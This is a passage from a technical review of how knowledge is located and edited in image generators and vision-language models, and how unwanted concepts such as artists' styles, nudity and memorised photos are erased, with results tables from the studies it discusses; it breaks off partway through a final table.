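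They replaced tracing with a more direct test, LocoGen. It gives most cross-attention layers the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and a few neighbouring layers the prompt "a painting". If the picture loses Van Gogh's style, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every run of *m* neighbouring layers, scores the images with CLIP, and looks for the smallest *m* that works. The table shows where the controlling layers begin:

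| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Two or three layers were enough in the Stable Diffusion models, and three to five in SD-XL. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, had the same locations as version 1.5, so the locations may depend more on the architecture than on the training data. In DeepFloyd, the layers varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president.

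This can still be consistent with the earlier finding that cross-attention layers are mostly not causal, because a layer may be necessary for a style without being able to produce it alone. Tracing tests whether one layer can restore an attribute after noise has damaged the prompt, while LocoGen tests whether changing a few layers can remove it.

The size of the effect is less clear than the headline result suggests. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swapped prompt, and the paper reports that they confirmed the change 92.58% of the time. They used a scale from 1, for no change, to 5, for a complete change, and any rating above 1 counted. The ratings for each attribute, in per cent, were:

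| Attribute | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100 | 96 | 87 | 59 |
| Objects | 92 | 81 | 62 | 39 |
| Style | 90 | 64 | 38 | 14 |

Across all attributes and models, 53% of ratings were 4 or 5. The swap usually changed who or what appeared in the picture, but it often only partly removed an artist's style.

LocoEdit applies the closed-form edit to the key and value matrices of the located layers. It removed styles, altered trademarked characters and updated facts in both Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SD-XL, although style edits had less effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. In DeepFloyd, it produced meaningless images. Basu and colleagues suggest that the text encoder is the cause. In CLIP, each word's vector can include information only from that word and earlier ones, so the vector for the subject's last word summarises the subject.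 In T5, which DeepFloyd uses, information flows in both directions and spreads across the prompt, so changing one word's vector isn't enough.

### Whether the located layers are better

LocoGen should be a better guide to editing than tracing, because it swaps the prompt that enters the same matrices that LocoEdit later rewrites. If swapping the prompt doesn't change the picture, there is little reason to expect that rewriting the matrices will.

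The evidence that editing only the located layers works better than editing all of them is weak. Basu and colleagues support this claim only with example pictures of objects and facts, in which editing every layer sometimes gave the wrong result. They don't report efficacy or specificity for either option, or results from editing random runs of layers of the same length. Those comparisons would be quick to run, since each edit takes seconds or less.

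LocoEdit's clearest advantage may be fewer side effects. On 320 prompts unrelated to the edits, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) of 30.04. After a style edit, the score was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with Diff-QuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with Diff-QuickFix. These differences are small, and the prompts describe ordinary objects on a beach or in a city, which are an easier test than TIME's neighbouring concepts. LocoEdit also changed objects slightly less than Diff-QuickFix, which could partly explain its smaller side effects.

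Hase and colleagues found that in language models, traced locations predicted almost nothing about where edits would succeed. The results for image generators are more mixed. Within the text encoder's self-attention layers, an edit's success depended on its location, but elsewhere, edits that ignored location also worked.

### After many edits

Each edit slightly shifts the vectors of neighbouring concepts, so the damage can add up. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 TIME edits at once, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%. The edits still worked, but they changed outputs they should not have affected much more often.

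Gandikota and colleagues ran the longest test. They took 1,000 artists whose styles Stable Diffusion can imitate, redirected some of the names to generic art, and protected the rest. They then generated pictures from ordinary COCO captions. LPIPS in the table measures how different a picture looks from the one that the unedited model produces from the same prompt and noise:

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
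|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The model still worked well after 50 erasures, showed some loss at 100, and had broken down by 500, even on captions unrelated to art. The researchers suggest that a generator needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability. A simpler explanation may be algebraic. Text vectors in this model have 768 entries, so a matrix can meet at most 768 independent constraints exactly, and the experiment always imposed about 1,000. The original weights already satisfied nearly all of them when few required a change, but when half did, no matrix could come close to satisfying both halves.

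When Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of only ten artists from an image generator, they had to protect the styles of at least 500 others to avoid visible changes to styles they had neither erased nor protected.

Diff-QuickFix removed the styles of 50 artists at once, lowering the CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Basu and colleagues didn't report how the edited model performed on ordinary captions, so it's unclear whether editing one layer of the text encoder preserves performance on them better than editing the U-Net does.

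### Diffusion transformers

All the cross-attention edits assume that the input *k* is known in advance. This is true in a U-Net, because every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. But in newer diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, the text vectors change from block to block, so an editor would need a different *k* for each block, and each *k* would depend on the picture and the denoising step.

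Flux also receives the prompt by two routes. According to *SHIFT* (2026), T5 supplies a vector for every token, and CLIP supplies a single vector, representing the whole prompt, that adjusts the normalisation and gating inside the blocks. Editing the matrices that process T5's vectors would leave CLIP's route unchanged.

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) compared three diffusion transformers, two of which, SANA and PixArt-α, keep ordinary cross-attention. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α, although some blocks still stood out. In Flux, interventions on the selected blocks had a much larger effect on copyrighted characters, places and celebrities than on animals, as scored by the VLM LLaVA. The paper concludes that Flux stores knowledge about animals more diffusely. That seems plausible, since dogs appear in far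 more varied training images than any one celebrity does, but a weak effect could also mean that the method missed some of the relevant blocks.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted LocoEdit to the newer models. LocoGen's prompt swap didn't directly apply to them, so the researchers set the key and value projections to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell on 100 random COCO captions. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in Flux.

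This test is cruder than the one it replaces because it finds the layers that matter most for following prompts in general, then uses the same three for every edit. LocoGen found different layers for styles and objects in SD-XL, so a general ranking could easily miss the best layers to edit for a particular concept. Setting the projections to zero may also exaggerate the importance of some layers, because later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

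## Correcting facts in models that answer questions about images

To answer a factual question about a photo, a VLM has to recognise what the photo shows and then recall a fact about it. Either step can fail, and editing the step that worked can add a second error without fixing the first.

### Wrong thing or wrong fact

*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two footballers, Lionel Messi of Inter Miami and Alexis Mac Allister of Liverpool. Suppose a user shows the model a photo of Messi and asks which team this person plays for, and the model answers "Liverpool". If the model has mistaken Messi for Mac Allister, the recognition needs correcting. If it has recognised Messi but has the wrong team for him, only the fact needs correcting.

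Suppose the model made the first mistake, but someone edits its stored fact about Mac Allister's team to say Inter Miami. The model now answers the question about the photo correctly, but it still mistakes Messi for Mac Allister, and it now gives the wrong team when a user asks about Mac Allister by name. A test that only repeats the question about the photo would count this edit as a success.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure consistency. They change the name a model gives for a photo, then ask a factual question about the photo and check whether the answer fits the new name. Fine-tuning the language model inside InstructBLIP changed the name in 98.5% of cases, but the factual answer fit the new name in only 9.1%, and almost none of the unrelated answers stayed the same. IKE had the best consistency on this model, at 49.1%. It leaves the weights unchanged and puts the correction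 in the prompt with some worked examples.

A model can also recognise the subject and know the fact, but fail to connect them. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 VLMs on photos whose subject the model had identified correctly. Eleven did worse on questions that showed the subject in a photo than on text-only questions that named it. The text-only questions usually went to the language model the VLM was built on. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the photo questions correctly, while its language model answered 30% of the text-only ones. GPT-4o scored 73% with photos and 77% with text, and Gemma-3-12B scored 40% on both. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a typical mistake of this kind, in which a model asked for the spouse of the person in the photo names the person in the photo instead.

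How common each error is depends on the test. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers of four open VLMs, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. When a model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, they asked again with the subject's name in the question, and counted the fact as unknown if the answer was still wrong. Unknown facts made up 51–64% of cases for plants and animals, and about 37% for celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models failed to recognise the subject in 6–26% of cases, and could recall the fact only when given the name in 13–21%.

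Results differ for newer models. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on a different set of questions, and 84.9% of the failures it analysed disappeared when the question named the subject. These models already had most of the facts they needed, so editing facts would have fixed only a minority of their errors.

### Tracing a question about a photo

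Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to VLMs. In a language model, researchers add noise to the few tokens that name the subject. In LLaVA the subject is in the image, which takes up 576 tokens, and adding noise to all of them damaged the input so badly that restoring even ten layers at a time didn't bring the answer back. Basu and colleagues changed the question instead:

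1. Show the model a photo of the Space Needle, ask "Which city is this building located in?", and store the activations.
2. Keep the photo but replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The probability of "Seattle" should fall.
3. Repeat the second run with stored activations pasted in at one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, and measure how far "Seattle" recovers.

In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect, and restoring one layer was enough to see it. In Vicuna-7B, the language model LLaVA was built on, the effect came from layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when the researchers restored five layers at once. Questions with a second condition, such as which film "this director" made in 2006, involved both early and middle layers.

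Basu and colleagues then used attention to follow the information from the image to the answer. In the first layer, the words "this building" drew information mostly from the last 36 or so image tokens. Around layers 16 and 17, attention carried information from those words to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. The researchers suggest that the last image tokens may summarise the picture. But LLaVA's image tokens are ordered row by row, so the last ones cover the bottom edge of the picture, and the pattern was the same in all three datasets. The model may instead attend most to the image tokens closest to the text.

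LLaVA probably doesn't look up the fact in its early layers. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the image tokens and used gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each layer, which avoids a separate run for every layer. In three LLaVA-type models, they found that only middle and late layers at the end of the question were important. Probes could detect the subject's identity only in the middle to late layers, and a model can hardly recall a fact about the Space Needle before recognising it. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, probes could detect the subject from the start, and the early layers mattered as they do in language models.

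The disagreement may come from the two different ways of corrupting the input. Basu and colleagues changed only the words, not the photo. Pasting early-layer activations back in at "this building" may therefore only restore the original question, which later layers can then answer from the photo. In that case, the trace shows where the model processes the question's wording, and the fact could be stored elsewhere.

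### Editing the early layers

MultEdit, the editing method of Basu and colleagues, changes one matrix in an early MLP. The input to edit, *k*, is the matrix's input at the last token of "this building". To find the output it should produce, they search by gradient descent for the vector *z* that makes the correct answer *o\** most likely:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; -\log P(o^{*} \mid \text{image, question}; z).$$

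The closed-form edit used for image generators then changes the matrix so that *k* gives approximately *z\**.

They tested this on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and brands. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 percentage points. They also tested facts about rare landmarks, which VLMs often don't know. There the probability reached 0.83, or 0.79 with rewording, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning did worse on every measure.

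These tests leave out new photos of the same building, and may seldom have included the same question about a different building, since the unrelated questions came from other datasets. The edit is most likely to fail in these two cases. If LLaVA hasn't yet recognised the building at this depth, *k* may depend on details of the particular photo, and the edit may not work on another. The same question about a different building also contains the words "this building", so the two inputs could be similar enough for the edit to change that answer too.

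### Editing what the model takes from the image

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, looked for the important image tokens as well as the important layers. They first converted the output of each attention block and MLP into a score for the answer word, much as the logit lens does, and found that deep layers contributed most. Then they added noise to one image token at a time and measured how far the next attention block's output *a* turned away from its original direction:

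$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - \cos(\tilde{a}, a)\big).$$

In the deep layers, the tokens with the largest effect lay on the object that the question was about.

Their editor, VisEdit, inserts a small trained network before one of these layers. The network compares the current photo with a stored example of the correction and changes the image tokens that matter to the question. It learns to identify these tokens partly from the scores *C*. VisEdit doesn't change the VLM's own weights, so it is closer to steering than to model editing in the strict sense.

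On E-VQA, a set of edits to answers about images, VisEdit made LLaVA-1.5-7B give the new answer 96.0% of the time. The model also gave the new answer 95.8% of the time for reworded questions and 94.7% for new images, while 94.1% of its answers to unrelated image questions stayed the same. Training without the attribution scores *C* lowered the average over all five measures from 96.1% to 93.9%.

Chen and colleagues also placed the editor at different depths in BLIP2-OPT, a smaller VLM:

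| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 (chosen by attribution) | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five measures, % | 93.6 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 95.8 | 88.0 |

Attribution identified the best of the seven layers, but layer 15 was almost as good and the first layer was only four points behind. Its main benefit was avoiding the last few layers.

### New images, further reasoning and many edits

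Some of the older benchmarks have become too easy. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, report that fine-tuning LLaVA on the corrections in VLKEB, a 2024 benchmark, gave 99.6% success on the edited questions, 99.4% on rewordings and 95.5% on new images. These scores don't measure damage to other answers, which was severe when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructBLIP. MMKE-Bench adds harder material, such as the meaning of a referee's gesture or facts about a user's own belongings. None of the five editing methods tested on it did best on every measure.

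An edited model should also reason from the new fact. If an edit changes who designed the building in a photo, the answer to "Where was its designer born?" should change too. *VLKEB* (2024) found that nearly all models and methods performed worse with each extra step of reasoning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning overfits to the edited examples. A model can also reach the correct final answer despite a wrong intermediate step, so the benchmark in *Hybrid-DMKG* (2025) also checks the intermediate answers.

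Most of these tests apply one edit to a fresh copy of the model, whereas a provider would need to make many edits to the same copy. As with image generators, small side effects can add up, and *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) notes that later edits can also partly overwrite earlier ones. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the editor's scores fell to nearly zero after only ten edits in a row. The editor computes each weight change with an auxiliary network trained on the original model, and these changes became useless as the model drifted from the original. The scores of LiveEdit, a method designed for long sequences of edits, stayed stable for 100 edits in the same test.

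*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested up to 1,000 edits, by which point LiveEdit's performance had also declined. The paper's method, VICE, stayed nearly stable. On new images of the edited subjects, it beat LiveEdit on LLaVA-1.5 by 12.7 points on E-VQA and 14.0 on VLKEB. LiveEdit remained competitive on reworded questions. Long sequences of edits are therefore less of an obstacle than they were, at least for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the two older models tested.

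### Does tracing show where to edit?

The case for tracing a fact before editing it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.
3. Therefore, tracing shows where to edit.

The first premise goes beyond what tracing measures. Tracing shows only which activations carry the information while the model runs; researchers have to infer which weights supplied it. In VLMs, the result also depends on how researchers corrupt the input, as the conflicting results for LLaVA show.

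Hase and colleagues tested the second premise in language models and found that a fact's trace was almost no help in predicting which layer to edit. At layer 6 of GPT-J, which the editing method ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger trace were even slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Results were similar for a second model and a second dataset, and for erasing or reinforcing facts instead of replacing them. Tracing was most informative for a task with no practical use, making the model answer correctly from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even then, it explained only 3% more of the variance. The researchers suggest that information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

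ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left little for tracing to predict, but tracing did no better at predicting how edits affected reworded prompts and similar subjects, or how well fine-tuning worked. Tracing has still been useful at a coarser level, as Hase and colleagues accept. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

The quality of the edit may also matter. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they used a simple steering vector, editing heads chosen by probes worked much better than editing random ones. When they used the best edit they could train, editing random heads often worked just as well, and for five of the 24 heads they tried individually, editing that head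 alone matched fine-tuning the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores something at that location. But the results suggest that finding the right location can help when the edit is simple.

For VLMs, there is less evidence on the second premise. MultEdit worked better in LLaVA's early layers than in later ones, though editing the later layers also had some success. VisEdit works well much deeper in the network, where it edits image tokens instead of the question's words. Both results are averages over many facts. Neither paper repeated the stricter test of Hase and colleagues, which would trace each fact separately, edit it at several layers, and check whether the trace predicts the best layer to edit.

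Venhoff and colleagues provide the best evidence that diagnosing why a model gets a fact wrong can guide a repair. They took questions that LLaVA-type models got wrong but their underlying language models got right, and copied early MLP outputs from the language model into the vision-language model. This recovered 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The method tests the diagnosis but isn't a practical fix, because it requires running the language model with the subject's name.

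Even if tracing does point to good layers, someone editing a model can find them by trial and error. Basu and colleagues themselves chose layer 2 for MultEdit by trying layers 0 to 5. Searching the whole network this way would take more computation but wouldn't require tracing.

### Supplying the fact instead

A user who knows the correct fact can put it in the prompt, or a retrieval system can look it up and add it. On E-VQA with LLaVA-1.5, IKE, which puts the correction in the prompt, gave the new answer 91.4% of the time, compared with 96.0% for VisEdit. IKE also changed about half of the answers to unrelated image questions, presumably because the correction was still in the prompt. A retrieval system that added the correction only when it was relevant should change fewer of these answers. IKE's lead in consistency on MC-MKE suggests that a model can reason more easily from a correction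 in its prompt than from one in its weights.

If a model has learned a fact but doesn't connect it with the photo, correcting its answer may not require new information. Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to reason in words before answering, which lets them name the subject first. Accuracy rose from 56% to 71% for Pixtral-Large, about level with its language model, and from 28% to 37% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. It fell by one percentage point for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

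Vo and colleagues used probes on a VLM's activations to predict what would go wrong, then had GPT-5 identify the subject, rewrite the question, supply a fact or repair a blurred image. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points in all four models. Much of this gain must come from GPT-5's own knowledge, since the facts it supplied could include the answer. The probes' contribution is also unclear, because the main results don't show how well the models would have done if GPT-5 had given every kind of help with every question. The probes were weakest at distinguishing facts the model hadn't stored from facts it had stored but couldn't retrieve, where they scored 53.5, compared with 49.8 for guessing.

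Retrieval can fail when the system misidentifies the subject of an image. If it mistakes Messi for Mac Allister, it will fetch an accurate article about the wrong player. Retrieval still seems the better choice for ordinary factual updates, since people can check and replace the stored text. Some editing methods now work in a similar way. VICE, for example, compares each question with a store of past edits to find the one that applies. Changing the weights makes most sense when the model has to run without such a store or there is no room for a longer prompt.

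## Removing unwanted concepts from image generators

Image generators trained on pictures from the internet can produce nudity, imitate living artists and sometimes copy a training photo almost exactly. Concept erasure means stopping a trained model from producing a chosen concept while preserving its other abilities. Retraining the model without the offending pictures would usually cost too much, so researchers change the trained model or the way it generates images.

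### Blocking, suppressing and deleting

People use "removing a concept" to mean several different things. Suppose a provider wants its model to stop imitating Van Gogh. The provider can refuse any prompt that contains his name and leave the model unchanged. It can steer every denoising step away from his style. Or it can change the weights so that the model no longer has the knowledge needed to imitate his style.

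Filtering prompts for specific words is easy, but many prompts lead to unwanted pictures without using an obvious word. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, give the example of "a gorgeous woman", which can produce nudity. A filter on the finished picture can catch such cases. But both kinds of filter are separate from the model, so they offer little protection once people can download the weights and run the model unfiltered.

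Suppression usually builds on the way generators already follow prompts. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z, \varnothing)].$$

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) subtracts another term that points towards unsafe content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that weak guidance of this kind leaves the unsafe content in place, while strong guidance also removes harmless features and lowers image quality.

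Editing a model's weights to remove a concept doesn't always delete it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish edits that destroy a model's ability to produce a concept from edits that only teach the model to avoid it. After either kind of edit, the model can draw something harmless when a user asks for the concept by name.

The right method depends on what the provider wants to remove and whether it releases the model's weights. No list of blocked words covers all nudity, so a company running its own service needs suppression or an output filter, and one releasing weights needs deletion. Blocking words is more useful for an artist's style, which usually has a name attached. A memorised photo may be private or under copyright, so its presence in released weights is a problem even if ordinary prompts no longer reproduce it. It is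 also a much narrower target, since a provider removing a memorised picture of a car still wants the model to draw cars.

### SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, suppress concepts with sparse autoencoders. They worked on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. The method has five steps:

1. Ablate the cross-attention blocks one at a time to find which matters most for objects and which for styles. Without the style block, the style almost disappeared.
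2. Generate pictures from 81,600 prompts and record the chosen block's output at each of 50 denoising steps. Each output is a 16 × 16 grid of vectors.
3. Train one SAE per block, with 20,480 features, on the vectors from all the steps together.
4. Score every feature *i* for the concept at each denoising step. If μ is a feature's average activation, the score is its share of all activation on pictures with the concept, minus its share on pictures without it:

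$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{with}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{without}}}.$$

5. While the model makes a new picture, reverse the top-scoring features wherever their activation *f* is above average, and decode the result:

$$f_i \rightarrow \gamma\,\mu_i^{\text{with}} f_i, \qquad \gamma < 0.$$

One feature per denoising step was enough to remove a style, and removing an object took about two on average. Strengthening a style's feature instead of reversing it adds the style to an image, which is useful for creative control.

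The reversal can be large. Cywiński and Deja used γ = −1 for every style but tuned it separately for each object, choosing −30 for cats. If a cat feature averages 2 on cat pictures and reaches 3 at some patch, the method sets it to −30 × 2 × 3 = −180, although SAE activations are normally zero or more.

UnlearnCanvas uses image classifiers to measure how often the removed concept is absent from images whose prompts name it, and how often the model can still generate other concepts. The table compares SAeUron with three methods that fine-tune the model. ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept, and CA trains it to generate a substitute. SalUn trains only the weights whose gradients suggest they matter most for the concept. This is a kind of localization, but it doesn't involve interpreting the selected weights. All figures are percentages except FID, where lower is better.

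| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 61.4 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |

SAeUron has the best balance on styles, but SalUn beats it on all three measures for objects. SAeUron's style result also depends on training the SAE on the styles to be removed. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the others. A provider would therefore need training prompts that include the concepts it is likely to remove.

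Training the two SAEs took 28 and 59 hours on one GPU, and using them makes generation about 10% slower, but the same SAEs work for every concept they have learned. Editing weights can be much faster than training SAEs. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a method that erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

### Finding the object without reversing the feature

UnlearnCanvas counts a concept such as a cat as erased when a classifier can no longer find it in the picture, even if the picture is ruined. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to check for visible damage such as grey blobs. The VLM found damage in 57% of the pictures that SAeUron made while erasing objects, and in 98% when the object was a bird, compared with 2% of pictures from the unmodified model. The VLM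 probably undercounted the damage. In a sample of pictures from *SAEmnesia* (2025), a successor to SAeUron that ties each concept to a single feature, people saw damage in 91% and the VLM found it in 40%.

Cassano and colleagues trace the damage to activations that the generator doesn't normally produce. With SAeUron's median multiplier, 28% of the values fell outside the usual range. Their alternative uses the SAE only to find the patches that contain the object, then overwrites those patches and their immediate neighbours with vectors from elsewhere in the same image.

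This reduced the rate of damaged pictures from 57% to 16%, while the share of objects removed hardly changed (87.2% before, 85.4% after). Styles survived more often (86.6%, up from 74.1%), but other objects slightly less often. Overwriting only the detected patches, without their neighbours, removed just 49% of the objects. With a different SAE, trained on labelled concepts, patch replacement averaged 95.3% over the three UnlearnCanvas measures for objects, one point above SalUn. So the features locate objects well, and much of SAeUron's weakness on objects comes from what it does after locating them.

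SAeUron can do better on nudity. On 4,703 pictures from prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content, a detector counted 743 exposed body parts with the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18 with SAeUron and 21 with patch replacement. But suppressing concepts can also harm general image generation. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which tested the same generator, SAeUron removed the target concepts in every case, but the average CLIP score for general image generation fell from 25.8 to 14.1. STEREO, which fine-tunes the model, removed them in 96.3% of cases and kept a score of 24.7.

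### Learning a direction for safety

Li and colleagues add one vector to the U-Net's bottleneck, the narrowest layer in the middle of the network. Earlier research had found that changing activations there alters the meaning of a picture, for example by adding a smile. To learn an "anti-sexual" direction, they first generate pictures of "a gorgeous person" while telling the model to avoid sexual content. They add noise to these pictures and ask the frozen model to reconstruct them from the same prompt without that instruction. The only thing they train is the added vector *c*:

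$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\; \sum_{x,\,t} \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{prompt}, c) \rVert^2.$$

The prompt no longer mentions what was left out of the pictures, so *c* has to supply that information. The method adds *c* to the bottleneck at every generation step. Learning the unwanted concept and subtracting it worked less well.

They tested a combination of anti-sexual and anti-violence vectors on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users. The share of pictures that two detectors judged inappropriate was:

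| Method | Without the vectors | With the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| SLD | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| ESD | 0.32 | 0.27 |

SLD alone works better than the vectors alone, and it requires no knowledge of the bottleneck. But adding the vectors improves both existing methods, and the vectors reduce image quality only slightly. FID rose from 14.1 to 16.0 with the vectors, compared with 19.4 for SLD.

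The directions are interpretable in a limited sense, because Li and colleagues choose the meaning first and train a vector to match it rather than discovering a concept already labelled inside the model. Their main experiments don't try other layers, so it's unclear how much using the bottleneck matters.

The comparison also omits an output filter. A provider could run the same two detectors on every finished image and withhold any that they flag. This would score zero on the benchmark because the benchmark uses those detectors, but some users would get no image and the detectors' mistakes would go unnoticed. Suppression is worthwhile mainly when users should still get a usable image.

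### Neurons that trigger memorised pictures

For a few prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces a near-copy of a training image whatever noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible among the cross-attention value layers, which pass information from the prompt to the image. They measured how many standard deviations each neuron's activation lay from its average on ordinary prompts. They switched off neurons whose deviation exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold until the first denoising step varied with the starting noise as it does for ordinary prompts. Then they switched neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and kept off only those needed to prevent the copying.

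Prompts that reproduced a training picture exactly had a median of four selected neurons, and one neuron was enough for 28 of them. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of these prompts. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The pictures still matched their prompts, and blocking up to 750 neurons had no clear effect on general image quality.

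This is some of the clearest evidence in the field that the choice of component matters. But adding four random tokens to the prompt, which requires no information about neurons, also brought the similarity down to 0.09, with a slightly worse match to the prompt. Removing neurons has the advantage when a developer wants to release the weights, because users can leave out the random tokens.

Some of the same researchers have since disputed that memorisation is confined to a few places in the network. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) found that different pruning methods select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture, and it recommends fine-tuning the whole model rather than pruning. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that their neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network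 carry it out. Switching off a trigger would then only suppress the copying, even though it changes the weights permanently.

Removing duplicates from training data may prevent much of the memorisation. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 or DeepFloyd, whose developers had removed more duplicates.

### What survives, and what else is lost

Several studies found that models can often still produce concepts or pictures that an erasure method had supposedly removed (Lu and colleagues; Kowalczuk and colleagues; Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, *EMMA*, 2025; Shi, Wei and colleagues, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, 2026).

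More thorough erasure methods tend to do more damage to unrelated concepts. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 70–75% of pictures after ESD or the closed-form edit UCE, but in only 52–53% after the two most thorough methods. One of those was STEREO, which had kept a high CLIP score in the comparison with SAeUron. CLIP scores for unrelated concepts in Lu and colleagues' tests fell only from about 31 to 29, so a high average score can hide the loss of many recognisable objects.

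Erasing a concept from an image generator usually does the most unintended damage to related concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erased the English springer, a breed of dog, and found that this mainly harmed closely related concepts, though pictures of oboes also got worse. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports similar damage to concepts that look like the erased one or often appear with it.

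EMMA measures the effect on a larger scale. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew objects recognisably about 94% of the time. After erasure with MACE, which combines a cross-attention edit with light fine-tuning, the figure was 91.6% for random other objects and 79.4% for objects similar to the erased one. After erasure with ESD, the figures were 87.8% and 74.6%. Erasing bicycles may therefore also make a model worse at drawing motorbikes.

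### Erasing the artist and keeping the movement

Artists' styles are the hardest case of this kind. Someone who erases Van Gogh probably wants to keep post-impressionism, but his brushwork and colours overlap with those of other painters in the movement. Wei and colleagues tested 40 styles and asked how often five similar ones survived each erasure. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Named style absent | Random other styles kept | Similar styles kept |
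|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32.2 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
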